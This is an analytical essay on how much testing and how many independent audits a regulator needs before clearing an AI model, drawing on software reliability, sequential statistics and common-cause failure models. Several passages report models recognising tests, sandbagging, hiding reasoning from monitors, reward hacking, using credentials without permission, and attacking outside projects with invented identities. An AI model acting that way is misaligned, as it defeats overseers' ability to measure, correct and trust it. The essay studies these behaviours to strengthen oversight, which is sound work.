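Engineers had this argument about aircraft software in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical amount of testing could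 confirm that the software met this standard.

They allowed one exception, for slow systems. If a system receives a new input only once a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the same confirmation takes 16 days. They doubted that this would help in practice, because slow systems usually do more work on each input and somebody still has to check whether the answer is right. AI models fit the exception better than flight controls do, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once, but the volume of real use can grow just as easily.

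Programmers normally repair faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the rate of improvement, using published data on six programs. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the threshold would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why the returns from testing diminish. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so the later ones take longer to find and matter less. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and being confident that it has not requires another long run of the software. By the same reasoning, if the developer retrains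 M after an auditor finds a problem, the earlier clean trials count for little. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true, which would cover this case.

Littlewood and Strigini also applied Bayes' theorem to failure-free testing. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and then sees it run for t hours without failure, should expect an even chance that it will run another t hours without failure. So if M completed three million test tasks without failure and customers then gave it a million tasks a day, that person should expect an even chance of a failure within three days.

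A regulator who starts with more knowledge can conclude more, but the extra confidence comes from the starting belief, not from the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who tests a system for a thousand hours and wants to believe it will run for a million without failing. The observer essentially has to believe that beforehand. They looked for other grounds for such a belief and found little. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior knowledge of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose ten previous models were all harmless, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%, which is lower than the 95% the regulator already gives M. To reach 99.9%, the developer would need 998 harmless models.

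Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the argument almost two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They thought the basic message still held, but cheap computing had made far longer tests possible. The doubt was now about the test set-up and the means of deciding whether an answer is right. They also complained that people kept quoting them as setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, when the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

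Their point about judging answers applies strongly to AI, because auditors increasingly use one model to grade another. Business Standard, reporting on an Anthropic paper of November 2026, gives the example of an automated judge that rates an answer containing harmful information as safe because it includes a warning. If a grader misses three harmful answers in ten at random, the auditor needs 4.3 million clean trials instead of three million. But if it always misses a certain type of harmful answer, more trials won't reveal that type.

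Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect refuse to assign probabilities to design faults, calling it a waste of effort and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who recommends one certification method over another is claiming that it makes accidents less likely, which is a claim about probability. This is persuasive, but it supports rough estimates better than claims of very small probabilities. British nuclear guidelines of the time took a sensible middle course by never letting an operator assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it did in tests. A plant that needed more safety therefore had to add separate protection. M's regulator could similarly refuse to credit any single audit with a miss probability below, say, 5%, so M would always need at least two audits.

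### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

An auditor who fixes the number of trials in advance may waste most of them. If M gives a working exploit on each of the first five attempts, there is little reason to run another thousand. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes a method for stopping early, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when it crosses an upper or lower limit.

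Suppose a dangerous M would give real help on one attempt in ten. A safe M never would, but on one attempt in a hundred the grader mistakes a harmless answer for a dangerous one. Each clean attempt is then 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, times more probable if M is safe. The probability that M is dangerous falls below the 0.1% threshold after 42 clean attempts in a row. Each apparent success multiplies the odds that M is dangerous by ten, and the auditor needs about 24 more clean attempts to offset it. If the regulator ends the audit once M is more likely dangerous than safe, two apparent successes in the first 19 attempts are enough to end it.

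The example needs only 42 attempts because it assumes that one in ten attempts with a dangerous M will reveal the danger. A model that gave real help once in a thousand attempts would get through 42 undetected about 96% of the time if the grader made no mistakes. The test distinguishes between two specified failure rates, and the regulator has to choose which rate counts as dangerous. Choosing one in a million would again require the four million trials.

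Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving over a test of fixed size in an idealised case. If the two error limits are equal, the average number of observations falls by between 36% and 75%, and by 51% when both limits are 5%. A regulator's limits are unequal, because a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm. When the limits are unequal and very small, the saving can almost vanish. For M, with a miss limit of 1.9% and a false alarm limit of 10%, their formulas give a saving of about 42% if M is safe and 62% if it is dangerous.

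Stopping early is valid only if the auditor uses a method designed for it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who repeats an ordinary significance test after every trial, and stops at the first significant result, will eventually get one even if nothing is wrong. AI testers are prone to this error because they often choose their next question, and decide when to stop, after seeing the last answer.

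Zhou and colleagues let auditors do both by treating an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on where the system will perform badly. If the system has no weak spot, the bets cannot make money on average, and the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 units at any point is therefore good evidence of a weak spot. A second set of bets tests the auditor's claim that the search will eventually succeed, and the system passes when the evidence against that claim is strong enough.

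In experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. But passing the audit shows that a system is sound only if the auditor would have found any weak spot it had. The method also counts a group of inputs as a weak spot only if the group makes up at least a chosen share of all use. If that share is 1%, the method does not cover a danger that arises in one request in a million.

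### Weak attempts and unrealistic questions

The counting so far assumes that a dangerous M would eventually fail the auditor's test, but it might not if the test is poor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the auditor's prompts and tools could never bring out a dangerous ability that M has. Then the miss probability cannot fall below 10%, and even a billion clean trials leave the probability that M is dangerous at about 0.5%, five times the threshold. Past a certain point, the auditor should spend money on better attempts instead of more of them, for example by giving M better tools, training it further on the task or hiring people who know the subject.

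A user's persistence matters as well as their skill. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts that seem to fail will often produce a harmful answer when sent enough times. An auditor who tries each prompt once will record many of these as safe. Auditors can also search automatically for the most effective prompt, but Jones and colleagues note that such searches may miss a behaviour that exists, or find one so rare that no user would ever encounter it.

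Audit questions can also differ from what users ask. In a paper described by Business Standard, Anthropic criticises single-prompt tests because a model may refuse a request at first and grant it after several follow-ups. In its example, a user planning a romance scam pretends to be helping a widowed relative find a partner. Anthropic would count the whole conversation as a failure if any answer was inappropriate. It also warns that test questions leak into training data, so a model can score well by recognising them.

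OpenAI has tried using real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. They finalised their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at what happened after release.

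Over several releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated closely (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. This comparison covers only the categories where both methods made predictions. In the simulation, the models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in real use.

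But for GPT-5.4 the simulation did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way models game their training. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and they think engineers can reduce those differences.

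Their method suits behaviour that turns up in ordinary conversations. They expected to detect new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of cases, the limit that 100,000 clean trials would establish under the 3/n rule. A service with ten million conversations a day could have 300 such cases daily without the developer learning of them beforehand. Replayed conversations are also a poor guide to what terrorists or professional hackers would try, because the sample probably includes few of them and they would adapt to the new model. Outside auditors can still use a version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with a public collection of chats and got weaker but informative predictions.

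### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. They estimated the probability of a bad answer to each question, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the model gave one. That probability can be above zero even if the model answered well every time. They then ranked the questions from most to least dangerous.

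The most dangerous question in a set of 1,000 is usually worse than the most dangerous in a set of 100. Jones and colleagues found that, on a suitable logarithmic scale, the probabilities for the worst questions lie close to a straight line when plotted against the size of the set. They fitted a line to the ten worst questions in a small test and extended it to estimate the worst question in a much larger set.

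One test of this method used requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When 900 questions were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error.

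A tenfold error is tolerable if M's forecast risk is a hundredth of the limit, but not if it is half the limit. The method has other weaknesses for a regulator. Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many questions as they tested, because checking a forecast for billions of questions would have been too expensive. They also drew the test questions and the questions standing in for real use from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when attackers change their approach.

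Newer methods estimate rare probabilities more directly, usually by breaking a rare event into less rare steps. Suppose one attempt in 100 gets a model a little closer to the failure, one in 100 of those gets closer still, and one in 100 of those reaches it. A tester can estimate this one-in-a-million event from a few thousand trials by estimating each step separately. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) samples a model's internal activity this way, because text is hard to change by small degrees. An auditor would need access to the model's internals to do the same.

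Other researchers test models from the outside. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), they got ten open-weight models and two frontier models to consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and estimated how often ordinary prompts would cause this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way than plain repetition to estimate how often a given question draws a harmful answer. Estimates for 30% of a set of questions reliably forecast the worst risk in the other 70%. But the 7,725 questions were paraphrases of only 309, so the other 70% may have closely resembled those already tested.

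Methods like these depend on some warning of the failure. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a mechanical part breaks under too much stress, whereas software fails on particular combinations of events that nobody would guess. A language model's output changes more gradually with its input than most software's does, which is probably why the forecasts work at all. But if someone had secretly trained M to misbehave in response to one exact phrase, its answers to prompts without that phrase might give no hint of it.

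### When the model cannot do the task

An auditor doesn't need to count rare failures if M is unable to do the dangerous task, because even a million requests for a working pathogen would then produce none. Littlewood and Strigini drew a related distinction in 2011 between evidence that software seldom fails and evidence that it has no faults. They thought engineers should make more use of the second kind, particularly for systems that stay in service for a long time.

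The auditor still has to show that M's inability is real. Suppose causing the harm requires designing a DNA sequence, and M fails at simplified versions of that problem even with its safeguards off, good tools and extra training on the subject. A model that can't do the easy version presumably can't do the hard one. The regulator's remaining doubt is whether the auditor has made a mistake, such as overlooking a route to the harm that avoids this step. The odds calculation applies to that doubt. M needs one audit with a miss probability below 1.9%, or several weaker ones. Each might involve dozens or hundreds of attempts instead of millions, because a model that has an ability will usually show it fairly often when testers try hard to elicit it.

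This argument gets weaker as models improve. A model that fails at the first step of a ten-step task is a long way from causing harm, so small errors in the test won't matter. A model that completes eight steps could complete the other two next month with a better prompt or a new tool. A stronger model is also better able to recognise a test and fail on purpose. If there is a 10% chance that a capable M would do so, its failure divides the odds that M is capable by at most 10, however many tasks it fails.

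Eventually the model passes the tests for a dangerous capability, and its developer can no longer claim that the model lacks it. This happened to several companies in 2025 with capabilities relevant to biological weapons. The safety argument then depends on the safeguards, and the auditor has to work out again how much testing is needed.

Suppose M can do the task and attackers will make 100,000 attempts to get past its filters. If one success would cause the harm, the filters must let through no more than one attempt in 100 million to keep the total risk below 0.1%, and showing that would take 300 million clean trials. If only one success in 10,000 would lead to the harm, 30,000 clean trials would be enough. But the regulator would then be relying on that one-in-10,000 figure, which no test of M can measure because it depends on the attackers' skill, money and materials.

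## Why several audits can share one blind spot

Three clean audits bring M's probability of harm below the threshold only if their misses are unrelated. If each audit misses 20% of dangerous systems and all three miss the same ones, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 1%, ten times the threshold.

A common-cause miss occurs when several audits miss the same problem for the same reason. The auditors may share a tool, a copy of the model or a source of information that misleads them all. Auditors who work independently may also overlook the same problem because it is hard to detect.

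### Programs written apart that failed together

Engineers have tried to make software safer by having several people write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The method assumes that separately written programs will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

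Knight and Leveson gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, a different set for each. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million.

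Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million cases. If the failures had been unrelated, this would have happened on about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, though the Irvine program failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall.

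The students had made the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the program by the student with the most experience of such systems had several of them.

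The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for others. Supporters of the voting method still attacked it, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed the experiment. The lesson for M is that separate offices are not enough, because auditors who have read the same papers will probably think of the same routes to a pathogen and overlook the same one. A regulator could test for this by hiding known dangers in a set of models, giving every auditor the whole set, and checking whether they miss the same dangers.

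### Tests that the model recognises

Audits can also fail together because M recognises their tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

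Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unasked. They also assume the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

To find out how often models notice unprompted that they are being tested, testers search the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The table draws on Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, on *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.7, and on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for the rest. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. Apollo is an outside group that tests models for deception.

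| Model | Test | Share of runs in which the model voiced awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Apollo's deception tests, 2025 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests and effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One of Anthropic's alignment tests | About 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Past coding tasks, replayed by OpenAI | 2.8% |
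| GPT-6 Astra | The same coding tasks | 9.6% |

Measured rates of test awareness depend heavily on the test, so only figures from the same tests are comparable, and those are rising. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The true rates are probably higher, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Anthropic said in June that awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". For the earlier Mythos Preview, researchers examined the model's internal activity and found signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on its system card. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) warns, however, that such readings can reflect the format of a prompt rather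 than suspicion.

The evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Some of the best comes from an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed one of Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals for being in a test. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo had found no gross misbehaviour in the same model, but the model voiced so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not think its tests provided much evidence either way.

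Other results are weaker. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another, on open-weight models, in which doing so had at most a small effect on their answers. Across all its tests of GPT-5, Apollo saw less deception where the model was more aware of being tested, but it found no consistent link within any one test. The overall pattern may have arisen only because the tests that looked most artificial also gave the model the least reason to deceive. A model that tries to game a test can also misjudge what it measures, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in about 70% of runs of an Apollo test of deliberate underperformance, according to the news site Forkast.

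Developers have tried several remedies. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 after the model recognised all three scenarios on which the suite's many variants were based (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI tests models by replaying real work, as it did with real conversations before GPT-5.4. When it asked another model to pick the genuine run from a pair, that model chose the replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if replays were indistinguishable from genuine runs. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol in these replays, and 57% fewer after OpenAI dropped every task in which either model voiced awareness of being tested. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness still might.

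A regulator could mix each auditor's transcripts with real conversations and ask the audited model to tell them apart. If the model easily picks out the tests from two auditors, the auditors' clean results should not count as two separate confirmations. The check needs care, because Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to draw out one model's awareness of being tested could do little better than chance on another model.

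### The same version, deadline and documents

Outside auditors test whatever the developer gives them. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, which studies biological risks, several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with the outer filters switched off that rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so if OpenAI had given outside teams only those, every team would have missed that the model itself rarely refused.

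According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safeguards diverted about 8% of the tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Another firm, Vals AI, met refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. No number of firms testing that version could have measured what the model knew about those subjects.

Shared deadlines and documents can also create a common blind spot. If every auditor gets only the last two weeks before launch, none can run a test that takes a month. If they all start from the developer's list of threats, they will all tend to skip any threat it leaves out.

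These causes are the easiest to notice because they leave records. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, want every audit to record the model version, rules and filters running during the test, and who could have altered the evidence. In their words, "unknown is not independent", so if a company withholds this information, the regulator should assume that its components are shared. A regulator could also require a digital fingerprint of each version an auditor tests and compare it with the fingerprint of the version the public gets. To check the documents, it could have one auditor write a list of dangers before opening the developer's file.

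### Borrowed tests and shared contractors

Few organisations specialise in testing frontier models, so the same ones appear in several companies' audits. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks curated by the security firm Gray Swan to test whether GPT-6 Astra would obey malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 cites a Gray Swan benchmark for the same weakness. If Gray Swan's testers have overlooked a type of attack, neither company's good scores show whether its model resists it. Apollo has also tested models from both companies. Britain's institute ran a simulation for Astra on a version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic published.

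Auditors can have good reasons to share benchmarks and subcontractors. A good shared benchmark lets a regulator compare systems, and a small specialist firm may know more than a large general one. But M's regulator should ask each auditor for a list of its test sets, tools and subcontractors, and compare the lists. If three audits all used the same set of attacks, the regulator has seen only one test of M's resistance to them. It could then pay an auditor to write new attacks in private.

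### Trusting the model's written reasoning

Auditors often rely on a model's written reasoning to learn why it did something, and this has exposed a great deal of misbehaviour. But if the reasoning leaves out what matters, several audits that depend on it will all fail for the same reason.

Audits that rely on a model's written reasoning are becoming more likely to share a blind spot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information and has more control over what it writes. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform without being caught, it succeeded even against monitors designed to detect that. In most of these tests the model was told to hide, so the results show that it can hide, not that it is inclined to. Astra can also do much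 more than earlier models without writing down any reasoning.

Measured rates of test awareness also depend on the model's written reasoning. If M's successor voices suspicion half as often as M, it may suspect tests less often, or it may just write its suspicions down less often. The regulator could ask each auditor which of its conclusions would hold without the written reasoning. OpenAI thinks that a model's actions alone would expose many highly destructive acts, but not subtler ones, such as deliberately poor work on safety research. Audits that find no sign of the subtler acts therefore share a weakness, because they all rely on that reasoning.

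### Graders that make the same mistakes

Auditors who leave the grading to AI models also inherit the graders' errors, and using several graders helps less than one would expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. Kohli gave the nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

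Kohli then measured how closely the judges' errors coincided and calculated that the nine judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%.

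Choosing one judge from each family lowered the figure slightly, to 1.93 votes, and the three most similar pairs of judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step also increased the overlap. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would carry between four and six votes on the same kind of question.

The overlap also appears outside sentence puzzles. Kohli again found about two votes when the same models chose the better of two chatbot answers, and cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 models and found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent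 judges would have. On a set of safety questions, their accuracy fell to about 71% and their errors overlapped just as much.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use Kohli's result to estimate the common-cause share, or beta, which is the fraction of an audit's misses that are common-cause misses. For auditors who each miss 10% of dangers, they get about 46%, which they treat as an upper estimate. An engineering standard for safety electronics puts beta between 0.5% and 5% for equipment of deliberately different designs. The 46% is a rough guide for M at best, because Kohli's judges labelled sentences and did not investigate a model.

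Finding shared grading errors takes fairly little expert grading. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items, so a regulator could have experts grade a few hundred of M's answers, including many dangerous ones, and see which mistakes the AI graders share. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set of this kind. In their tests, adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models err on different questions. However, the three leading models alone were slightly more accurate than the mixed panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

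### Three teams and one model

GPT-6 Astra is a good case for comparison because OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo all looked for misbehaviour before its release in September 2026.

| Team | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very hard hacking problems, with forbidden targets planted nearby | No attacks on the planted targets |
| OpenAI | 54,218 past coding tasks, replayed | 34 serious violations, such as using a secret credential without permission |
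| AI Security Institute | Simulated hacking problems with internet access apparently left on by accident | Attacks on outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs |
| AI Security Institute | Safety research at a simulated AI company | No sabotage |
| Apollo | Simulated research on AI welfare | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs |

OpenAI and the institute tested for much the same behaviour, whether Astra will attack something out of bounds when it is stuck. OpenAI used planted targets, and the institute used the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, so a regulator with only OpenAI's result would have had a clean audit, although OpenAI calls that result limited evidence. The institute found Astra writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to get the project's developers to accept it. When the instructions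 more explicitly ruled out the internet, this fell to 2 runs in 500. The results may differ because the institute modelled its test on recent real attacks, while OpenAI's planted targets were part of the test equipment.

The institute's finding could still be a false alarm. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have attacked only because it correctly suspected this. The institute is running more experiments on this. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted bounds, so a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated offers little reassurance.

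An audit can also miss rare behaviour by running too few tests. Apollo found 17 false labels, but a team that ran the same test 500 times would have had a 43% chance of finding none. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had three days with the model and Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs. The same doubt applies to the institute's finding of no sabotage, since that test was also a simulation, so a regulator shouldn't treat the two results as separate confirmations.

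Agreement between teams is hard to interpret without knowing how each one worked. In September, Anthropic reported that findings by METR, an outside evaluator, were consistent with Anthropic's own on how much its newest models speed up AI research. That agreement is stronger evidence if METR used different tasks and data. The four groups that found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its launch may all have tried the same kinds of attack, or they may have tried many kinds and run out of time. A regulator could tell which if it had required them to keep logs.

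## Counting audits that are not independent

The dangers that real audits miss are partly correlated. To work out how many clean audits M needs, the regulator has to estimate how often its auditors miss the same danger.

### A floor under the miss probability

Engineers who protect nuclear plants with backup equipment have the same problem. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), they have known since the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of accident risks from the 1970s, that shared causes are a dominant reason backup systems fail. Their beta-factor model divides each component's failures into those that affect every component at once and those that affect it alone. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this model to auditors.

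Audits are of one kind if they share whatever makes them miss together, such as a set of test scenarios. With probability g, every audit of that kind misses a dangerous system. Otherwise each audit misses it separately, with probability q. One audit therefore misses with probability g + (1 − g)q, and the chance that k audits all miss is

g + (1 − g)qᵏ

Each extra audit shrinks the second term but leaves g unchanged, so the chance that they all miss never falls below g.

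The common-cause share, beta, is g divided by the miss probability of a single audit. Suppose each of M's audits misses 20% of dangerous systems and beta is 0.46. Then g is 0.2 × 0.46, or 0.092, and q must be about 0.119 for the total miss probability to be 20%. In every 1,000 systems like M, 50 are dangerous, and an average of 4.6 of those will pass every audit of this kind, however many there are. Each audit catches most of the other dangerous systems.

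| Clean audits of one kind | Dangerous systems left, of 50 | Probability that M is dangerous | Probability after one more clean audit, of an unrelated kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.21% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 0.55% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 0.49% | 0.098% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.48% | 0.097% |

Three clean audits of the same kind leave M at 0.49%, and seven more barely change it. If the audits' misses were unrelated, the first three would have brought M down to 0.04%. After those three, one clean audit of a different kind, also with a 20% miss probability, lowers M to just under the 0.1% threshold.

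The margin is so thin that four clean audits would leave M just above the threshold if its starting probability were 5.1% instead of 5%. If each audit also raised a false alarm on 10% of safe systems, four clean audits would leave M at 0.15%. The regulator could get stronger evidence from four audits by commissioning two of each kind. If the second kind has the same common-cause share as the first, four clean results would then leave M at 0.06%, or 0.09% with the false alarms.

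Audits of one kind alone could be enough to clear M if they overlapped much less. Three would be enough if beta were below about 6%, and some larger number would be enough if beta were below 9.5%. The engineering standard's range for deliberately different equipment, 0.5% to 5%, would be low enough. With beta at 46%, the regulator needs a different kind of audit.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital controls in nuclear plants, explains that a common cause failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor, which lets the cause reach several components. For M, the cause might be its ability to recognise tests, and the coupling factor might be a library of scenarios that all the auditors use. The regulator may be unable to change M's ability, but it can require each auditor to write its own scenarios.

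Ghanem and Al-Bander's version of the model gives each shared component its own probability of making every auditor miss a dangerous system. Suppose the shared scenarios do so for 5% of dangerous systems, reliance on M's written reasoning for 3%, and testing the same early version of M for 1.5%. If these causes are independent, g is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.985, or about 9.2%. Using separate scenarios would lower the floor for M from 0.48% to 0.23%, and also ending the reliance on written reasoning would lower it to 0.08%. But nobody has measured such probabilities, and the formula overstates g if two components fail through the same mechanism. For now, the formula is more useful for deciding which shared component to remove than for calculating M's risk.

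### The effective number of audits

Statisticians often ask how many independent sources a group of dependent ones is worth. Suppose n auditors each estimate how often M gives dangerous answers, and their estimates have the same variance v, a measure of how widely they scatter around the truth. If the estimates are independent, their average has a variance of v/n. If every pair has a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance of the average is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). Independent auditors would achieve the same variance if their number were

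n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of independent auditors never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between auditors, however many there are. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand auditors provide less evidence than two independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that when sources have correlated errors, the limits on their precision can be surprisingly low, and the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. In Kohli's study of AI judges, the average correlation was 0.39. At that correlation, any number of judges is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones, and the first five judges provided 90% of what all nine did.

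For M, two audits of the same kind both miss 10.5% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent. That gives a correlation of (0.105 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.41. Three audits are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind can't raise that number above about 2.5.

Putting this number into Bayes' theorem would be a mistake. A regulator that treated a very large group of audits as 2.47 independent ones would estimate the chance that they all miss as 0.2 to the power 2.47, or about 1.9%. That would put M just under the threshold, whereas the common-cause model, with the same correlation, leaves M at 0.48%. The effective number describes how accurate an average is, but clearing M after a run of clean results depends on the probability that every audit missed, which the correlation between pairs does not determine.

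### Systems that are hard for everyone

Auditors can miss the same dangers even if they share nothing. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why separately written programs fail on the same inputs, as those by Knight and Leveson's students did. They considered all the programmers who might have written a program and, for each input, the fraction who would get it wrong.

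Let h be the fraction of programs that fail on a given input. The probability that a randomly chosen program fails is the average of h over all inputs. Two programs chosen separately both fail on a given input with probability h², so their probability of both failing across all inputs is the average of h². This equals the square of the average of h plus the variance of h. The two programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

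Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The difference arises because the same condition applies to both coins, even though neither influences the other.

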